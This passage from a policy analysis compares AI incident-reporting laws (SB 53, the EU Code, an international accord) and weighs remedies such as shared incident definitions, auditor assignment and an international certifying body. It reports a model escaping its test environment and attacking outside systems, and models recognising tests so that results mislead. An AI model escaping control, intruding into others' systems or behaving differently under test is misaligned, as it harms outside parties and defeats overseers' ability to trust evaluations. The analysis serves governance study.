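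Having several regimes also lets governments learn from each other's mistakes. Wiener's admission gives California a reason to amend its definition. It also gives New York and Illinois a reason to check the definitions in their similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. All three states could copy the EU Code's text. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* defends SB 53 partly as a way to produce evidence for later laws. The Hugging Face incident has provided useful evidence, although that evidence probably did not come from the law's reporting duty.

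### Remedies

Readers can use the table of reporting duties to test any remedy fairly strictly, by asking whether the developer's duties would have been different if governments had adopted that remedy before the escape.

Recognising only rules that are at least as strict would not have changed anything in the table. SB 53's recognition clause already requires this, and the event falls outside California's definition whether or not a developer uses the clause. The requirement prevents a weaker rule from replacing a good one, but it can't fill a gap in the original rule.

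Deciding when to accept the European report is also difficult because neither the EU Code nor SB 53 is stricter overall. The Code covers more intrusions, while SB 53 probably covers more cases of deception. A regulator should therefore compare them duty by duty and accept the European report only for the kinds of incident that the Code covers at least as well as SB 53 does.

Shared incident definitions would have made the largest difference for the least effort. If SB 53 counted any unauthorised entry into an outside system by a developer's agent, the first entry in its column would change to "yes", and the developer would have to report the incident to Cal OES within 15 days. With a common definition, a developer could also no longer argue that another respected text treats the event as minor. This remedy has some support, since OpenAI and the government leaders who signed September's joint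 call both want common reporting.

The definition would benefit from levels of severity, because agents probably run into permission errors all the time and officials could not read a report about each one. An agent entering somebody else's system could require a quick report, while attempts that the controls blocked could go into a periodic count. The definition should also specify who reports when an outside body runs the test. The EU Code, SB 53 and the accord all put their duties on developers, but a government institute was testing Mythos 5 when the model attacked outsiders in July.

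Governments might agree on the weakest definition, because it would require the fewest of them to change their laws. They could avoid this by agreeing on a minimum and letting each country require more. Developers would still face some differences between countries, but no government could treat an actual intrusion as too minor to report.

Mutual recognition of evaluations would not have affected the reporting duty, which does not depend on a test result. It would help in disputes about whether a developer should have foreseen the escape, because the developer could no longer reject a method that several governments had accepted. UNU proposes a similar idea, "governance passports", which would be auditable records of how a developer trained, tested and monitored its models.

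Mutual recognition of test results is a riskier remedy for AI than for, say, electrical safety, because models can learn to recognise tests. If a model has learned to recognise one institute's test, the result may be misleading, and every country that accepts it repeats the mistake. Governments could reduce this risk by recognising each other's methods while keeping some tests of their own that developers have never seen. They could also require developers to report how results change when the model appears not to suspect a test, which is roughly what cheema wants from Anthropic.

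Auditor accreditation would have affected only the accord and the ISO standard, and ISO certification already has a version of it. Under the accord, accreditation could ensure that auditors know how to inspect an agent's test environment. But for the report to leave the company, the accreditation body would also have to require auditors to tell a public authority about an escape that the company had kept quiet. CSIS notes that California's abandoned SB 1047 would have placed duties on auditors as well as developers, so legislators have considered regulating auditors before.

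The experiment in Gujarat suggests that who chooses and pays the auditor matters as much as the auditor's qualifications. Developers could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could assign auditors from an accredited list and recheck some of their work. There may be too few qualified auditors to assign them purely at random, and some would have conflicts of interest because they do other work for developers. But even letting the body choose from three suitable firms would make auditor shopping much harder.

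The most ambitious remedy is an international body that certifies countries. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, call it the International AI Organization and model it on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' rules against money laundering. It would work as follows:

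1. Governments agree on minimum standards for civilian AI.
2. The organisation checks whether each country's laws and regulators meet them. National regulators continue to deal with the companies.
3. Certified countries ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified ones. They can also stop exporting specialised chips to them.
4. A country may have to enforce these bans to keep its own certificate.

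Governments are usually tempted to leave the enforcement of an international rule to others. The last step counters that temptation, because a government that failed to enforce the bans would risk losing its own access to the market.

If the minimum standards had included a duty to report escapes, this system would have changed almost every entry in the table. The United States has no federal law of this kind, so it would have had to pass one or lose its certificate. Losing the certificate would have threatened the country's AI exports, a far larger penalty than SB 53's $1 million. Differences between countries' definitions would also have been much harder to exploit, because every certified country would have had to meet the same minimum.

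However, a threat to ban products that include American AI isn't very credible, at least until the organisation has many members and good alternatives to American models. The ban would cover a great deal of the world's software and badly hurt the countries imposing it. The United States would also be unlikely to join, because the Trump administration rejects international control of AI.

Trager and colleagues recognise part of this problem. Their plan depends on enough agreement about minimum standards, and they suggest that a smaller group of countries could begin and admit others later. They also warn that governments might try to use a monitoring organisation to obtain frontier developers' technology. Certifying countries instead of companies reduces this danger, because each country's own regulator would do the inspecting. But the organisation would then have to trust regulators it could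 check only occasionally, and it might not notice a lenient one for a while.

A smaller group could start with a condition on its own market and leave the import bans for later. The countries behind the joint call could require any developer that sells models to their citizens to report an escape into outside systems within five days, even if it injured no one or the model was still in testing. Developers might delay a few releases in protest, but sending one report to several governments takes very little work, and would give them little reason to leave a market that includes Germany, Canada and Australia.
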